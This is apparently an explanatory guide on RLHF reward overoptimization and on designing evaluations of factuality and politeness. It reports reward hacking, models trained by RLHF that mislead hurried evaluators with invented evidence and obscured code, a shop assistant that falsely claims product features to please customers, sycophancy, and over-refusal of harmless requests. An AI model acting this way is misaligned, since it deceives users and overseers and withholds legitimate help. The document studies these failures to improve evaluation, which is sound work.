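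*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* trains a separate model for each goal, such as correctness or conciseness, for 300 steps from the same starting point. It then trains a single model to learn from these specialists, with correctness as the first priority, instead of averaging their parameters. In pilot runs, specialists rewarded for good reasoning taught correctness better than one rewarded only for right answers, probably because their reward gave more detailed feedback. A claim-by-claim factuality score might have the same advantage over a single pass-or-fail score.

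The last option is to let the user or developer request a level of each property, as SteerLM does with ratings in the prompt. The training data must then include answers that are both polite and accurate. If most of the polite examples are vague or wrong, requesting more politeness may also make the model's answers vaguer or less accurate.

A prompt can have a similar effect without training, though less predictably. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five prompts that asked for increasing warmth, and its score on school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the user was upset kept the score at 90.4%. With Llama 8B, the warmest prompt raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved the model's accuracy in medical reasoning.

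Prompting models for accuracy can also make them colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them then failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings appropriately. In a smaller test, a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of four assistants.

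## How can one tell whether the property improved or only its score?

A rising reward score is weak evidence of improvement, because training pushes the score up whether or not the answers get better. Ratings from a judge not used in training are stronger evidence, as are comparisons between the finished model and versions that skipped one or both training stages. The evaluation should include prompts on which the score is likely to measure the property inaccurately, and enough of them to distinguish a real change from noise.

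### A chain of approximations

Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described RLHF as a "chain of approximations" in which any step can take the result further from the goal. The developer wants true answers, but judges record which answers seem true to them in the time they have. The reward model predicts those judgements, and the policy is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If hurried judges tend to trust answers with exact dates, for example, the reward model may give such answers higher scores, and the policy may start making up dates.

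Schulman said in the same talk that overoptimising a proxy makes the true objective "get better, then get worse", according to Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy can score just as highly on new prompts because the score itself is flawed, so testing on unseen prompts is not enough if the same reward model scores the responses.

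### Where true quality peaks

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers had improved.

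They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked one about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, though. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The experiment uses the gold model's score as its measure of quality, but that measure is imperfect.

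Averaged over many prompts, the results followed a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly it fades. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The peak is where the slope is zero:

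$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen for illustration, the curve peaks at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.48, where the KL divergence is about 20. The table also shows the curve for a slightly smaller $\beta$. A score of 0 is the starting model's average, and each unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

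| KL divergence | True score, β = 0.20 | True score, β = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 35 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 148 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

In the first column, a developer who trained until the KL divergence reached 148 would lose the whole gain, while the proxy score would probably still be rising. The second column shows the effect of a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that as the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell steadily while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

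More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

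Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data, but not at ten times those lengths. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus unrelated noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, so true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall.

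In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't produce better answers at a given distance from that point, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The experiments also leave out one link in Schulman's chain, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, while real judges make mistakes.

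### What later studies confirm and correct

The same curve fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality and found that correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the problem as common to RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers.

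Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 1,000 to a million comparisons would raise it by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

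Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with $\log M$, because moving further would require more information than the comparisons contain. But they tested this by selecting or reweighting finished answers. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same gain, so a limit found with best-of-n sampling doesn't apply to it.

How far a model can safely move from its reference model also varies. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the reference model led to severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL divergences without an immediate collapse. Training with the usual KL penalty remained stable, which suggests that the penalty can help more than Gao and colleagues observed.

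Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues' equation predicts that dividing the same distance into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the true score. The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) partly support this. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

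### When judges approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human evaluators to test the link that the gold model leaves out. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the model's choice was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

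One reward model for question answering was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
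| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent at least as long on the answers written after RLHF, so they hadn't become careless. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's arguments. After RLHF, those arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and one passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

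In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. As a result, the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

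They repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompt but shortened or withheld the passages as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, since real judges can't check everything either.

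The original result is still good evidence of what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model can check whether a claim is true, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in a simulated shop, where an assistant had product information that the customer couldn't see. The assistant was Llama 3 8B, tested before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. The share of answers claiming that a product had the feature the customer wanted rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about it.

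When the product did have the feature, the share also rose, from 87.5% to 97.8%. A test with only such products would have shown higher accuracy. Tests of factuality therefore need to include questions whose correct answer is "no" or "unknown".

### Comparing four models

A developer can separate the effects of the two stages by training three models from one base model and comparing all four on the same prompts.

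| | No reward training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | Base model, $B$ | Reward only, $R$ |
| Instruction tuning | Tuned model, $S$ | Both stages, $SR$ |

The reward adds $R - B$ to the base model and $SR - S$ to the tuned one. If the second gain is larger, instruction tuning has made the reward more effective. In Sagtani and Garg's fault-diagnosis study, the reward added 1.6 points without demonstrations but only 0.2 with them. Someone who compared only $B$ and $SR$ would see a gain of 52 points and might credit the reward with much of it.

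The base model needs a prompt with a few sample answers, or its score will mostly reflect its failure to answer in the right format. The other models should be tested with the same prompt, and also without it if users won't be using it. All four models should have the same sampling settings and maximum answer length. The two reward runs should use the same reward, prompts and number of updates. Saving several versions during each run lets the developer plot the independent score against KL divergence and look for a peak.

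A second reward model is the independent check that requires the fewest resources. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check can show when a policy is exploiting one reward model's quirks, but it can't detect errors that the judges made throughout the data.

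To test whether factuality improved, people with sources and ample time should check a small sample of the answers. Any automatic checker should use different evidence from the checker used in training, since changing the evidence changed the ranking of methods in Amatya and colleagues' tests. For politeness, the judges should resemble the intended users and read the whole conversation without knowing which model wrote the answer.

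The developer should report each model's answer length, refusal rate, number of claims and number of supported claims, because a model can raise its precision by saying less. The developer should also test each factual question in several versions, including one where the user is sad and one where the user states a false belief, because warm models made the most extra errors in such cases. Another version should have the user state a true belief, so that a model can't score well by contradicting everyone.

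### How many prompts are enough?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. Some questions are hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation.

Suppose an answer is either correct or incorrect. Let $q$ be the share of prompts on which only one of the two models is correct, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy that the test should detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts is about

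$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 73% and the models differ on 15% of prompts, then $n$ is 7.84 × 0.1491 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 prompts. Testing each model on a separate set would require about 3,550 prompts per model. Detecting a 10-point difference requires only about 150 prompts if the models differ on 20% of them. With the 125 questions in MASK, the honesty test that Shi and colleagues used, a developer could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, again assuming the models differ on 20% of prompts.

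Testing whether the reward helps the tuned model more than the base model takes a larger sample, because it compares two differences. If those differences vary independently from prompt to prompt, detecting a 3-point gap between them takes about twice as many prompts, or 2,600.

Politeness may be easier to judge by comparing two answers directly than by rating each one. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 780 comparisons, if there are no ties.

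Several answers to the same question aren't independent evidence, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. Claims in the same biography aren't independent either. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get 20 claims wrong in one biography, so 100 biographies with 30 claims each provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated claims.

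The same paper's method checks the test by running it on two samples from one model, where any clear difference must come from the test. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported error is 40% too small, the true error is about 1.7 times as large.

Testing many properties also produces false positives. With ten independent measures and no real change, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 40%, so the developer should choose the main measures in advance. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Testing on more prompts won't reveal whether a second training run would give the same result, so the developer has to repeat the training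 to find out.

### What different results suggest

The table lists patterns that point to particular failures. None is conclusive alone, but each suggests what to check next.

| Pattern | Likely failure | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises, but a second reward model's score falls | The policy is exploiting the first reward model | Use an earlier version, or collect comparisons on current answers |
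| Both reward models' scores and quick approval rise, but checked accuracy doesn't | The judges reward persuasive errors | Give judges sources and more time |
| Precision rises while supported claims fall and refusals increase | The model is saying less | Reward coverage as well |
| The tuned model makes more false claims than the prompted base model | The demonstrations may contain unfamiliar facts | Check them against what the base model knows |
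| Accuracy holds on plain questions but falls when users are sad or mistaken | The model is putting agreement or comfort first | Add examples of tactful correction |
| The reward helps the tuned model but not the base model | The base model rarely writes answers worth rewarding | Keep the instruction-tuning stage |
| $S$ and $SR$ score about the same on every measure | The reward adds little, or the test is too small | Check whether sampled answers differ in reward |

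Reading the answers can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Lambert's warning signs include stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging, excessive apologies, flattery and refusals of harmless requests. An early Llama 2 chat model, for example, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. He adds that the choice of training data and the system prompt can also cause such refusals, so a refusal doesn't prove that RLHF went too far.

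Persuasive errors are harder to catch this way, because they can mislead developers too. For at least part of the sample, the person checking should work out the correct answer from the sources before reading the model's argument.
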